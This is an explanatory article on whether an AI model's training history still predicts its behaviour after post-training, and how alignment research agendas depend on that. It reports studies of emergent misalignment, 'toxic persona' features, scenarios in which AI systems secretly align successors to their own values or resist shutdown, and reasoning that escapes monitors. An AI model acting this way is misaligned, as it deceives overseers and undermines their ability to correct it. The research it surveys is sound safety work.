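# Which AI alignment research depends on training data continuing to predict behaviour

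## What it means for training history to predict behaviour

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, including in situations that nobody checked beforehand. They mostly study large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude and software agents that write code or operate a computer. Developers train these models first on a very large body of general text, then on a smaller amount of more carefully chosen material that turns them into assistants.

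Some alignment researchers add stories and articles in which AI systems behave well to the training data, or remove documents that teach dangerous skills, and expect the finished model to behave differently as a result. For this to work, the model's training history, meaning the content and order of everything developers trained it on, must still help to predict its behaviour after all the later training. Researchers who work on training objectives, tests, oversight and containment depend on this much less.

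### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and takes longest. The training program splits a very large corpus into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make each token more probable given the tokens before it. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the objective as maximising the sum of log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), averaged over the corpus. This objective doesn't distinguish good conduct from bad, so it rewards accurate prediction of the next token in a fraudster's email as much as in a nurse's notes.

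Midtraining usually keeps this objective and changes the data. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training. The data are typically more specialised (code, mathematics, text laid out as instructions), with general text mixed in. Alignment researchers also use midtraining to insert synthetic documents, which are machine-written texts in the style of articles, stories or papers, because this stage is far shorter than pretraining and takes less compute to repeat.

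All later training is called post-training. It often starts with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example conversations to increase the probability it gives to each example's response, given the prompt. This is still imitation, but of a much narrower target.

Preference training targets qualities such as tone or harmlessness, for which nobody can write down a single correct answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the classic two-step method. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict their choices. The language model is then trained to score well with that second model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the second model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the language model as a reference.

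Reinforcement learning (RL) makes behaviour more likely when it earns a higher score. This describes the second step of classic preference training, but the score now often comes from a checker that verifies an outcome, such as whether a proof is valid, a program runs or an agent finished the job, and the model has no example answer to copy. *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that RL cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes, so earlier stages determine what RL has to work with. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports second-hand that the same RL recipe brought strong gains in reasoning on Qwen, Alibaba's model family, but failed on Meta's Llama, apparently because only Qwen's midtraining had been dense in reasoning. This case concerns skill and has no direct bearing on conduct, but it is an example of early data changing what a later stage does.

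The order of training stages varies more than textbook diagrams suggest. The reasoning version of Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, went through fine-tuning, then DPO, then RL (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). The K2 Team (2026) trained five separate RL specialists for its largest model, merged them, and fine-tuned on examples last (*K2-Horizon*). According to *What Broke & Why*, developers often skip preference training for reasoning and agent work. The stages also differ in length. Ettinger and colleagues report that the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took roughly 56 days, with 47 spent on pretraining, midtraining and a stage on long documents, and nine on all of post-training. These durations don't measure each stage's influence, because post-training, though short, acts directly on the behaviour that users see.

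### The definition

Write O for the objective a model was last optimised for, T for its test results, D for its training history, and B for its behaviour in some situation that the tests did not cover. Training history is predictive if

P(B | O, T, D) ≠ P(B | O, T).

Training history predicts behaviour if a forecaster who already knows the model's objective and every test result would still forecast its behaviour better after learning what it was trained on.

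Suppose a developer trains two models on different early data, then gives both the same final objective, and both pass all 1,000 tests. In use, an agent built on either model sometimes finds a password that would let it skip a human approval, a situation no test covered. The first model, whose early data included many accounts of AI systems stopping to ask, behaves well in 90% of these cases, and the second in 40%. Someone who knows only the objective and the test results (O and T), and thinks either history equally likely, can do no better than forecast 65% for both. Someone who also knows each model's early data (D) forecasts 90% and 40%, which cuts the average squared error of the forecasts by more than a quarter, from about 0.23 to 0.165.

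A perfect score on 1,000 tests supports the conclusion, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, but only for situations drawn from the same pool as the tests. That bound doesn't cover the password case, which is out of distribution because it is unlike anything in training or testing. The post *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that models that behave identically in training can behave radically differently in deployment, depending on the motivation behind their behaviour.

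Whether history counts as predictive under this definition depends on which tests the developer has already run. If the developer adds a test with a stray password in it, the two models get different results, and D then adds little to the prediction for that case. Better testing reduces the predictive value of history, so a claim that "data matters" is incomplete unless it specifies those tests.

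It is also easy to satisfy, since any difference between the two probabilities will do. A funder cares about how large the difference is and whether it concerns conduct. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, show that early training data can have a lasting effect that is little use for predicting conduct. They re-ran the official midtraining of a one-billion-parameter Olmo model and used coin flips to decide which of two matched documents to insert. A single exposure raised the probability of an inserted document by about 2% per token on average, and 89% of that effect remained after fine-tuning, DPO and two rounds of RL. But the effect is a slight familiarity with particular texts, and it gives no indication of whether the model would use the password.

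Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, come closer to the invented example. They made six copies of one partly pretrained model, trained each on a further 500 million tokens of a single kind of text, then fine-tuned them all identically. The copies then scored within about a point of each other on following instructions, refusing harmful requests and general capability. They diverged in the next stage of training, which was again identical and neither rewarded nor punished refusal. Under DPO aimed at helpfulness, the refusal rate fell by 32 percentage points in the copy trained on ordinary web text and by 24 in the copy trained on harmful scenarios with critiques. Under RL on an arithmetic task, the drops were 17 and 6 points.

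This case fits the definition imperfectly, because the copies matched on tests run before the last training stage, and a new refusal test afterwards would have exposed the gap. The copy that kept more of its refusals also refused more harmless requests. Its advantage fell from about nine points to half a point when the same 500 million tokens came after 4 trillion tokens of pretraining instead of 49 billion.

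### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that training data shapes behaviour may mean any of these:

1. Early data affects the base model, the one that comes out of pretraining and midtraining.
2. The effect survives post-training.
3. The effect survives in far more capable systems than today's.

The claims about base models and post-training need different evidence. To test the first, a researcher trains two base models on different data and compares them. To test the second, the researcher must also take both models through the later stages of training, and the result may depend on how much training those stages contain. An effect that survives light fine-tuning and DPO might not survive prolonged RL. Researchers say that an effect of early data "washes out" when later training removes it. There is some reason to expect early effects to resist this. *The Finetuner's Fallacy*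 (2026) cites two studies from 2025 in which post-training had more trouble removing behaviours acquired in pretraining than the reverse. It also cites work finding that RL on a model's own attempts favours, among the solutions to a task, the one closest to the starting model. That tendency protects an early disposition only while the disposition is compatible with a high score, because when the best-scoring behaviour is far from the starting model, even the closest solution requires a large change.

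Nobody can run the experiment for far more capable systems, so that claim rests on extrapolation, and what is known about scale is mixed. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, trained simple image classifiers first on randomly labelled pictures and then mostly on correctly labelled ones. The small networks stayed permanently worse for the bad start, whereas for the largest ones it hardly mattered what had come first. In language models of 100 million to a billion parameters, where the researchers increased the training data along with the model, starting on code or Finnish still left every size worse at English. They measured how well a network learns later material, which is some distance from whether it is honest. I̶n̶

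 their results, what seems to count is a network's size relative to the amount it has to learn, and that ratio need not rise as AI systems become more capable.

### Path dependence

All three claims depend on how path-dependent training is. Path dependence is the degree to which the final model depends on what it learned earlier and in what order, not only on the final objective.

A model's weights depend partly on the order of its training data, because training moves them in small steps and each step starts from where the last one ended. *Commutator Memory* (Sweeney, 2026) calculates this effect for one step of size η on data source A and one on source B. The two possible orders give weights that differ by roughly η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B), where g is the slope of the model's error on a source and H is the curvature, the rate at which that slope changes as the weights move. Across four language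 models, this quantity could be used to identify which of two trained models came from which order in 92% of cases, against 50% by chance. This trace of the order fades with further training.

Whether such traces grow into lasting differences in behaviour depends on whether later training preserves the network's early circuits, the groups of connected units that do a particular job. If path dependence is strong, later training builds on these circuits, so inspecting the model halfway through training gives a good forecast of the final model, even if it becomes much more capable in between. If path dependence is weak, more powerful circuits replace the early ones and different orders of data lead to much the same result. The findings from the halfway inspection then go out of date.

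Two models with different training histories could remain different for most of training, then become alike when a general-purpose circuit forms late and displaces whatever had kept them apart. Researchers who took measurements before that point would report stable safety properties. They would be right about every model measured so far, but the finding might not hold for models trained past that point.

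Even when path dependence is strong, training data may predict behaviour poorly. If the outcome depended on chance factors such as the random starting weights, different runs on the same data would produce models that behave differently. The degree of path dependence probably varies between training procedures, in which case developers could partly choose it.

### Personas and the alignment prior

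To continue text by and about all sorts of people, a language model has to model those people to some extent. A persona is a character, with traits and goals, that a model has learned to simulate in this way. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that post-training mostly selects and refines one such character, the Assistant, though they are unsure how well the account will hold as post-training grows. The account would help explain why models trained on examples of insecure code can start to express a wish to harm people, since the training would favour the sort of character who writes such code unprompted. The wider effect goes away when the prompts in the training examples explicitly ask for insecure code. On this view, the characters that post-training selects from come from earlier training data. When Marks and colleagues began a response for one Claude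 model with words about concealing a secret goal, the model filled in "making paperclips", a stock motive from stories about AI takeover that they think post-training is very unlikely to have taught.

The alignment prior is a way to quantify the same idea. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws on when told to act as a particular persona, here an AI assistant. In the paper's experiment, adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI cut the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. In statistics, a prior is a belief held before seeing the evidence. If post-training worked like evidence that favoured an aligned character over a misaligned one by 100 to 1, the 45% would fall to about 0.8% and the 9% to about 0.1%. The absolute gap between the two models would nearly close, but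 the ratio would stay large. If both characters would have earned the same scores throughout training, the evidence would favour neither and the prior would not change. Marks and colleagues consider the strict form of this analogy too strong, and real training can also build behaviour that no earlier character had.

### The practical question

Adding texts about well-behaved AI and removing dangerous material are history-dependent strategies, because their benefit shrinks or disappears if the effects of early data fade during later training. A test-based strategy relies on objectives, evaluations, oversight or containment, whatever the model was trained on earlier. Funders can compare research agendas by estimating how much of each one's value would remain if the effects of early data did not survive post-training, or survived it only in systems about as capable as today's.

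## How to tell whether a research agenda depends on training history

Five questions help to estimate how much of a proposal's value would remain if later training erased the effects of early data:

1. What does the work change or measure?
2. At which stage of training does it act?
3. What has to last until deployment: a disposition, a gap in knowledge, an internal representation, or nothing?
4. If later training erases early effects, does the benefit vanish, shrink or reverse?
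5. Would ordinary tests reveal the loss?

### What has to last

Suppose one team wants to remove papers on engineering viruses from a pretraining corpus, and another wants to add stories about honest AI systems. The filtering team needs the model to still lack this knowledge at deployment, and can check by asking the finished model virology questions. The story team needs the model to still be disposed to honesty, which is harder to check because a disposition can disappear in situations that nobody thinks to test.

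Knowledge of a rule can also outlast the disposition to follow it. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) had a model act as a dispatcher who decides which of five ships to send on a trading run. They first trained it on 190 million tokens of synthetic documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules even when this costs money. Then they fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the highest profit pointed to the same ship. In test cases where they pointed to different ships, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. A second version, fine-tuned with 164 of the examples replaced by ones that favoured profit, followed it 13% of the time. Yet in ordinary chat the two versions showed about the same knowledge of the charter and were about equally likely to state a preference for rules over profit.

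A developer who relied on chat tests would have missed the change, but one test in which the charter conflicted with profit would have exposed it. In another experiment, which used reinforcement learning and a different model, the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its written reasoning before picking the profitable ship. The trading world is fictional, and the researchers warn that their procedure may differ from what AI companies do.

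Erasure can leave a developer worse off than if it had never done the work. This happens if staff hear the model recite its charter, trust the model more, and cut back on human review.

The stage of training at which a method is applied matters less than it seems to. Applying a method earlier leaves more training afterwards that could erase its effect, but a method applied very late can still rely on something the model learned very early.

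### Three classes

Let V_kept be the value of a piece of research if early effects survive until deployment, and V_erased its value if they don't. In both cases, compare the result with the same training pipeline without that research. Then

dependence = 1 − V_erased / V_kept.

An agenda's dependence on training history is 1 minus the ratio of its benefit when early features don't survive to its benefit when they do. The agenda is independent if this number is close to 0, partly dependent if it is clearly between 0 and 1, and fully dependent if it is close to 1, or above 1 because the benefit reverses. Suppose an auditing method finds 8 out of 10 planted faults when early features survive, and 5 out of 10 when they don't. Its dependence is 1 − 5/8, or about 0.38, so it is partly dependent. For most agendas nobody has measured either value, so the classification is a judgement that new evidence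 can overturn.

Comparing the model with one trained through the same pipeline, but without midtraining on the charter, avoids crediting midtraining with what fine-tuning taught. When Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that openly demonstrated five of the charter's clauses, the models learned those five fully with or without that midtraining, so midtraining did not account for that result.

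The table applies these definitions to the main agendas and a few narrower ones that are hard to place. Control here means restrictions and monitoring that should prevent serious harm even if the model is trying to cause it.

| Agenda | What must last until deployment | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portrayal of AI in training text | A disposition | Fully dependent | The texts help only by changing the character that post-training starts from |
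| Data filtering | A gap in knowledge | Fully dependent | Later documents or search tools can supply what the filter removed |
| Midtraining on a written specification | A disposition | Fully dependent | The specification helps only if it changes what later training teaches |
| Predicting values from training environments | A traceable link from training to values | Fully dependent | Without the link there is nothing to predict from |
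| Inoculation prompting | Early associations until fine-tuning, then its effect on the model | Partly dependent | The prompt draws on earlier learning, but developers can test and replace it |
| Interpretability audits | An internal representation | Partly dependent | Known features may fall out of use, but auditors can look for new ones |
| Oversight that reads a model's reasoning | Readable reasoning | Partly dependent | Reviewers lose the reasoning but can still check actions |
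| Oversight of actions and results | Nothing | Independent | Reviewers check what the model does, whatever the cause |
| Reward design | Nothing from early training | Independent | It changes what the final objective rewards |
| Evaluations | Nothing | Independent | Testers measure the finished model |
| Control | Nothing | Independent | Developers design it for a model that may be misaligned |

Midtraining on a written specification depends on training history, as the table suggests, even though its purpose is to improve a later stage. The developer writes a document on how the model should behave, generates many texts that discuss it, and trains the model on those texts before fine-tuning. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values depending on which specification was used in midtraining. In its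 toy example, one model's specification justified a set of cheese preferences by affordability, and the other's justified them by loyalty to America. After the same fine-tuning, each model generalised according to the value in its specification. This benefit is real, but it comes entirely from the difference between the two training histories. If later training removes the effect of that difference, only the cheese preferences are left, and fine-tuning alone would have taught those.

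Oversight needs two rows, one for reading a model's reasoning and one for checking what it does. Current reasoning models write out intermediate steps in ordinary language before they answer, and reviewers can read those steps for signs of bad intent. Models first learned to write that way from human text. If heavy RL pushed a model towards a private shorthand that served the task better, reading its reasoning would stop working as oversight, but checking the finished code or the bank transfer would work as well as before. Marks and colleagues say it is unclear whether their persona account predicts that reasoning will stay readable.

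Reward design meets the definition of independence because a good reward doesn't need the early data to have left anything good behind, but the same reward may still have different effects on different starting models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used RL to reward two versions of a reasoning model for bad advice, one with safety training and one without. The version without it became substantially more misaligned.

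### Emergent misalignment

Inoculation prompting is the hardest agenda to place, and understanding it requires knowing about emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that follows training on a narrow task. Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes that the user hadn't asked for. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 6% of its answers to 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. The broad misbehaviour largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course.

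The persona account explains the difference by the character each example suggests. Someone who slips a vulnerability into a stranger's program is probably careless or malicious, while someone who writes one for a class is doing the assignment.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a different explanation, in which fine-tuning on insecure code degrades the internal structures that keep a model aligned. The misalignment would then result from fragile post-training, and the explanation wouldn't depend on villains in the pretraining data. But Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and bad advice made it about as misaligned as the normal version. That model had much less alignment to degrade, though it had still been trained as a helpful assistant. RL on bad advice also produced the effect, even though a single score per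 answer carries far less information than a full example answer. Wang and colleagues infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

Nadaf's experiment tests this more directly. He took a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before any harmful fine-tuning and had it read identical answers twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as careful. He derived a small set of directions from the differences in its internal activity. Removing those directions from the model's activity throughout a harmful fine-tune reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding the derived directions to the untouched model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

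This does not prove that pretraining supplied the character. The model had already been post-trained as an assistant, and Nadaf acknowledges that the directions could have formed then. Removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so the intervention may block learning in general in that part of the network. The security-course result did not replicate well in his model either. Versions he trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for versions trained on the course material. The expected difference appeared only in the direction of the first training step.

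*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used a synthetic testbed small enough for researchers to vary the pretraining corpus. It reports that, for a task that was hard to learn, misbehaviour spread more widely when pretraining had included more of the misaligned variant. The spread, measured relative to misbehaviour on the trained task, rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. For an easy task, the pretraining mixture hardly mattered. In ordinary language models, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a test question before narrow fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. This held for both the pretrained model and the assistant built from it. So a model's earlier state helps to forecast how it will respond to bad training, although the second result is a correlation and doesn't show which documents were responsible.

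### Inoculation prompting

If the damage comes from what an example implies about the speaker, a developer can reduce it by changing the implication without changing the example. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) begin each training example with a short instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, then leave the instruction out when the model is in use. In their simplest demonstration, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the instruction was "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English. For insecure code and two other datasets that cause emergent misalignment, the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" sharply reduced the broad misbehaviour, while the model still learned the narrow behaviour in each dataset.

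Tan and colleagues favour the explanation that the instruction makes the trait less surprising to the model. In next-token training, the direct push on the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If an instruction raises p from 0.1 to 0.9, the push falls from 0.9 to 0.1. This leaves little pressure on the model to adopt the trait everywhere. The explanation fits their finding that a placebo instruction with almost the same wording, which mentioned writing code but not the errors in it, had no protective effect.

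The method acts during fine-tuning but still depends on earlier training, because an instruction can make a trait unsurprising only if the model already connects the two. Tan and colleagues tested this by creating such a connection. They trained a small Qwen model to answer in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". Then they fine-tuned it on answers in capitalised Spanish. "You are Bob" now worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish, only because of what the model had learned in the previous stage. "You are Alice" worked less well than a direct instruction to use capitals.

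Two further results suggest that the method works better when the starting model can be instructed to show the unwanted behaviour. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in a concurrent paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that instructions that bring out the behaviour more strongly before training protect against it better afterwards. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that such instructions often fail to bring out harmful advice at all, possibly because the model refuses. The best of the researchers' ten rephrasings asked the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor". If refusal is the cause, safety training that makes a model less willing to play a villain also makes it harder to inoculate.

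Inoculation prompting therefore belongs in the partly dependent class. If heavy RL weakened a model's old associations with words like "malicious", today's instructions would lose some of their effect. A developer would find out quickly, since it can measure how strongly an instruction brings out a trait without a full training run, and could then look for another instruction. What happens after fine-tuning is less clear. Tan and colleagues studied only supervised fine-tuning, and they could still bring out the suppressed traits with various prompts. They cite work in which similar instructions helped during RL, but this doesn't show that the protection would survive a long RL stage that comes later.

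### Interpretability audits

In an interpretability audit, auditors look inside the finished model for signs of traits such as deception or malice. Like inoculation, the audit happens late, and it depends on training history through its tools. Auditors often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity down into many features, each tending to respond to one recognisable thing. They identify the feature for deception by looking at which texts activate each feature most. If the assistant's deception activates the same feature as a liar in a novel, auditors have a huge supply of labelled examples.

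There is good evidence that assistants reuse representations learned in pretraining. Marks and colleagues cite several studies in which autoencoders trained on a pretrained model still worked on the assistant built from it. Another study they cite found that a direction associated with being a helpful assistant already existed before post-training, when it seemed to represent helpful human professionals.

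Wang and colleagues trained an autoencoder on a sample of GPT-4o's pretraining data, then used it to compare the finished assistant's activity before and after harmful fine-tuning. They narrowed 2.1 million features down to the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The most effective one, which they called "toxic persona", activates on quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text. Adding it to the ordinary model's activity caused misalignment, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed misalignment. In some cases the feature revealed a problem before the usual tests of the model's answers did.

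In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature in one of them, Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. They then searched a million web documents for the ones that activated such features most, and found many fictional villains and accounts of domination and abuse. This doesn't show that those texts created the features, and the web sample was only a substitute for training data that the models' developers have not published. Fine-tuning models on the documents themselves mostly made them incoherent without making them clearly misaligned. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that another model wrote from the same material did cause some misalignment, up to about 10% in Gemma 3 27B.

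Marks and colleagues, in a post on a blog run by the AI company Anthropic, add a caveat they call a streetlight effect, which applies to most of this evidence. Features carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features that post-training creates, so researchers would find mostly the former even if the latter were common. The methods can also miss new features, because there is no reason to expect an autoencoder that learned its features from pretraining data to contain a separate feature for something that only post-training produced. Vetter and colleagues say that their method identifies only existing features that grow stronger or weaker.

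Researchers who looked for new features found them, though they made up under 1% of the total in one study that Marks and colleagues cite. Their number is a poor measure of their importance, since they often concerned refusal and responses to false information, which an auditor wants to understand. Marks and colleagues also expect that much more post-training would make finished models differ more from their pretrained versions. However, it did not seem to them that the persona account lost predictive power during 2025, when post-training grew considerably.

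Audits depend only partly on training history, because auditors can adapt. If training data stopped predicting behaviour, they could still train a new autoencoder on the finished model, or compare models without naming any features in advance. But they would lose their supply of labelled human examples, and current audits get much of their speed and confidence from those examples. Ordinary tests would not reveal this loss, because a deception detector might not trigger either because the model is honest or because it has started to represent deception in a way the detector doesn't cover. To tell these cases apart, someone has to train a deceptive model on purpose, using as much RL as the real one had, and check that the audit catches it.

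### Predicting values from training environments

Some researchers want to forecast a model's values from the sequence of environments it trained in, without examining the model. Suppose an agent in a maze first learns to reach black plus signs and then red circles. The researcher uses this sequence to predict whether the agent will head for a red plus sign or a black circle, both of which are new to it. With enough such cases, a formula might predict the choices of agents trained on sequences nobody has tried yet.

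This research depends on training history by design. If the last environment alone determined the agent's choices, the formula would give every earlier environment a weight of zero, and the final objective would be enough to forecast those choices. That result would still be worth publishing, and a funder who wants to know whether early data matters might value it highly. But the method would no longer help developers choose early training, so the table lists it as fully dependent. Funders should therefore separate funding for research into whether history matters from funding for work that assumes a particular answer.

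### How the sorting goes wrong

The most likely mistake is to classify an agenda by when developers use its methods. This would wrongly count inoculation prompting and interpretability audits as independent of training history, because developers use them during or after post-training. A funder who wanted protection against later training erasing the effects of early training might then put half the budget into these two, only to find that both weakened in the same circumstances as the data work they were supposed to back up.

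Changes made late in training may not last, either. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless examples were enough to remove the misalignment that insecure code had caused. The model may have returned to a character more deeply rooted in its training, or small amounts of any later training may be able to undo a recent change. Reward design is therefore independent of training history only if RL comes at or near the end. In K2-Horizon, fine-tuning on examples followed the RL stage, so whatever the reward taught had to survive that fine-tuning.

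Broad labels group together methods that depend on training history to different degrees. "Interpretability" covers audits that search for known human traits and methods that compare two versions of a model without a prior list of traits. The second group depends much less on pretraining. "Oversight" covers both reading a model's reasoning and checking its results. When a proposal combines several methods, each part should get its own class, weighted by its share of the budget.

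Being in the independent class doesn't make a research agenda better. Evaluations, for example, don't need early effects to last, but they can still miss behaviour in situations they don't cover. An agenda's class can also change when training practice changes. Vetter and colleagues point out that filtering pretraining data may become less useful if future models keep learning after deployment. Such models would have no final training stage, so even work on rewards would have to show that its effects survive later learning.

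## Changing what training text says about AI

Language models train on many novels, news stories and safety papers about AI systems that deceive their makers, copy themselves to other computers or resist shutdown. Self-fulfilling misalignment is the hypothesis that training on these texts makes a model more likely to behave like the systems they describe. Tice and colleagues take the name from a March 2025 essay by the researcher Alex Turner. If the hypothesis is true, developers could also improve models' behaviour by training them on texts about well-behaved AI.

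### How a description could become behaviour

The hypothesis applies the persona account to text about AI. Developers tell a model that it is an AI assistant, either through fine-tuning or in a system prompt (standing instructions at the start of a conversation). To predict what such an assistant would say next, the model draws on its training text about AI systems in general.

This requires out-of-context learning, in which a model applies a statement from its training data in a situation where the statement doesn't appear. Suppose the data include a hundred articles saying that an assistant called Juniper always answers in French, but no conversations with Juniper. If a developer tells the trained model that it is Juniper and it answers in French, it is applying what the articles said, since it had no examples to copy.

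Changing what training text says about AI won't change a model's behaviour if the model doesn't apply what it has read to the assistant it plays, or if post-training includes so many examples of one particular assistant that general descriptions of AI no longer have much effect.

### Four models that read different things about AI

A clean test needs models that differ only in their training text about AI, so researchers have to pretrain them from scratch. Tice and colleagues did this with 6.9-billion-parameter models and presented the results at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. Several of the researchers work at Geodesic Research, a new lab for safety experiments that need a lot of computing power.

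Each model read 500 billion tokens of general web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining text. The midtraining text included longer and better documents, plus a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions so that the models would be familiar with the format of the test. Training one model cost about $35,000. The researchers compared four versions:

- an unfiltered model, trained on the ordinary corpus
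- a filtered model, trained after a keyword filter had removed most text about AI, about 9% of the pretraining corpus
- a model whose corpus also contained synthetic documents about misaligned AI, amounting to about 1% of the tokens in both stages
- a model whose corpus contained the same proportion of documents about aligned AI.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them from essays, podcasts and a textbook on AI safety. In one question, an AI system is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or make it secretly loyal to the system's own values. The misaligned action always brings something useful for many goals, such as more resources or protection from shutdown.

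For 2,671 of these questions, the researchers generated synthetic documents about AI systems in similar scenarios. For each question, about 2,800 documents showed the system taking the aligned action and about as many showed it taking the misaligned one, with its reasons for rejecting the alternative. The other 1,503 questions, which came from the textbook, had no matching documents.

| Training text | Base model, matched questions | Base model, unmatched questions | After post-training, matched questions | The same, when told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
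|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 34% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 28% |
| Misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| Aligned documents added | 9% | 6% | 13% | 9% |

The percentages give the share of misaligned choices. In the base models, the aligned documents reduced this share by far the most. The reduction was about as large on questions without matching documents, so the model had learned something more general than the answers to particular questions. Removing text about AI helped less. The misaligned documents raised the share by only six points on questions with matching documents and had no effect on the others.

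Tice and colleagues presented every question in both orders, so a model that guessed, or always picked the first option, would score 50%. The unfiltered model's 45% therefore doesn't show that ordinary models are inclined to misbehave almost half the time. They also report that the unfiltered model was the most inclined to choose an answer by its position, which pulls a score towards 50%. The aligned documents may have taught a model both which action a good AI system takes and how to tell the two actions apart.

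The unmatched questions are also fairly similar to the matched ones, since the same model wrote them in the same format and they cover similar risks. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. A capable model can therefore easily identify which answer the developers want. The test shows which action a small model predicts an AI assistant will choose, but not what an agent does when it finds an opportunity for misaligned action on its own during a long task.

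### What post-training left of the effect

Tice and colleagues then post-trained all four models in the same way, fine-tuning them on 2.15 million conversations and then applying DPO on about 270,000 pairs of answers. Before post-training, the unfiltered model and the one with aligned documents differed by 36 percentage points. Afterwards, 61% to 81% of that difference remained, depending on the system prompt.

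That is a lot, but the post-training hardly addressed the behaviour being tested. Its safety examples were mostly about refusing toxic or dangerous requests from users, while the test was about deception and power-seeking by the AI itself. With no description of the assistant in the prompt, the model with aligned documents got slightly worse, from 9% to 13%, which the researchers attribute to this mismatch. An early effect can easily survive later training that doesn't counteract it. The post-training also left out RL on verifiable tasks, which AI companies now use heavily.

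The model trained on documents about misaligned AI was the most misaligned of the four before post-training, but afterwards it made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. If so, training history still helps to predict behaviour, but a developer who looked only at the base model would wrongly expect it to end up more misaligned than the unfiltered one.

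In the same four models, post-training removed most of the differences on a personality test that measures traits such as narcissism and psychopathy, so some effects of the same documents can outlast others. Further fine-tuning on 728 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions barely changed the rates of misaligned choices. This is mildly encouraging, but this training, too, did not push the models to behave differently.

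Tice and colleagues also tested ordinary models of similar size. Without a description of the assistant, Olmo 3 7B made misaligned choices 15% of the time and its predecessor, Olmo 2 7B, 17%, compared with 13% for the model trained with added documents about aligned AI. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, Olmo 2 scored 8%, slightly better than the 9% for the model with the added documents. The Olmo models differ from that model in too many ways for a clean comparison, but their results show that a developer can get similar scores on this test without adding such documents.

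Adding the aligned documents modestly reduced capability. Average scores on seven standard benchmarks fell from 49% to between 45% and 47%, depending on when the researchers added the documents. The score on one science benchmark fell from 85% to 74% when they included the documents throughout pretraining. The researchers had the resources for only one run per condition, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

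### Early or late

Tice and colleagues also tried two versions that took less compute, in which they added the documents late. In one, the aligned documents appeared only during midtraining, roughly the last 10% of base training. In the other, the model finished midtraining as usual and then trained on another billion tokens, half of them synthetic.

Adding the documents late, either in midtraining or in an extra stage, affected the base model more than including them throughout training. Misaligned choices fell to 6% with midtraining and 1% with the extra stage, compared with 9% when the documents were included throughout. After post-training, with no description of the assistant, the rate was lowest for documents throughout (13%), followed by the extra stage (15%) and midtraining (24%). It was 35% with no documents at all.

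Tice and colleagues conclude that adding the synthetic documents only during midtraining gives most of the benefit of including them throughout training. By their own figures, it gave between about half and four-fifths of the benefit, depending on the system prompt. Adding the documents in a short extra stage instead gave more than 90%, with about a tenth as many synthetic tokens as including them throughout. Nobody has explained why the same 500 million synthetic tokens worked better in the extra stage than spread across midtraining.

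Misaligned documents also did more harm when they were introduced late in training. They raised the base model's misalignment rate to 67% when added during midtraining and to 74% when added in the extra stage. After post-training, both models were still about ten points worse than the unfiltered one. The same kind of document had ended up helping when it appeared throughout training.

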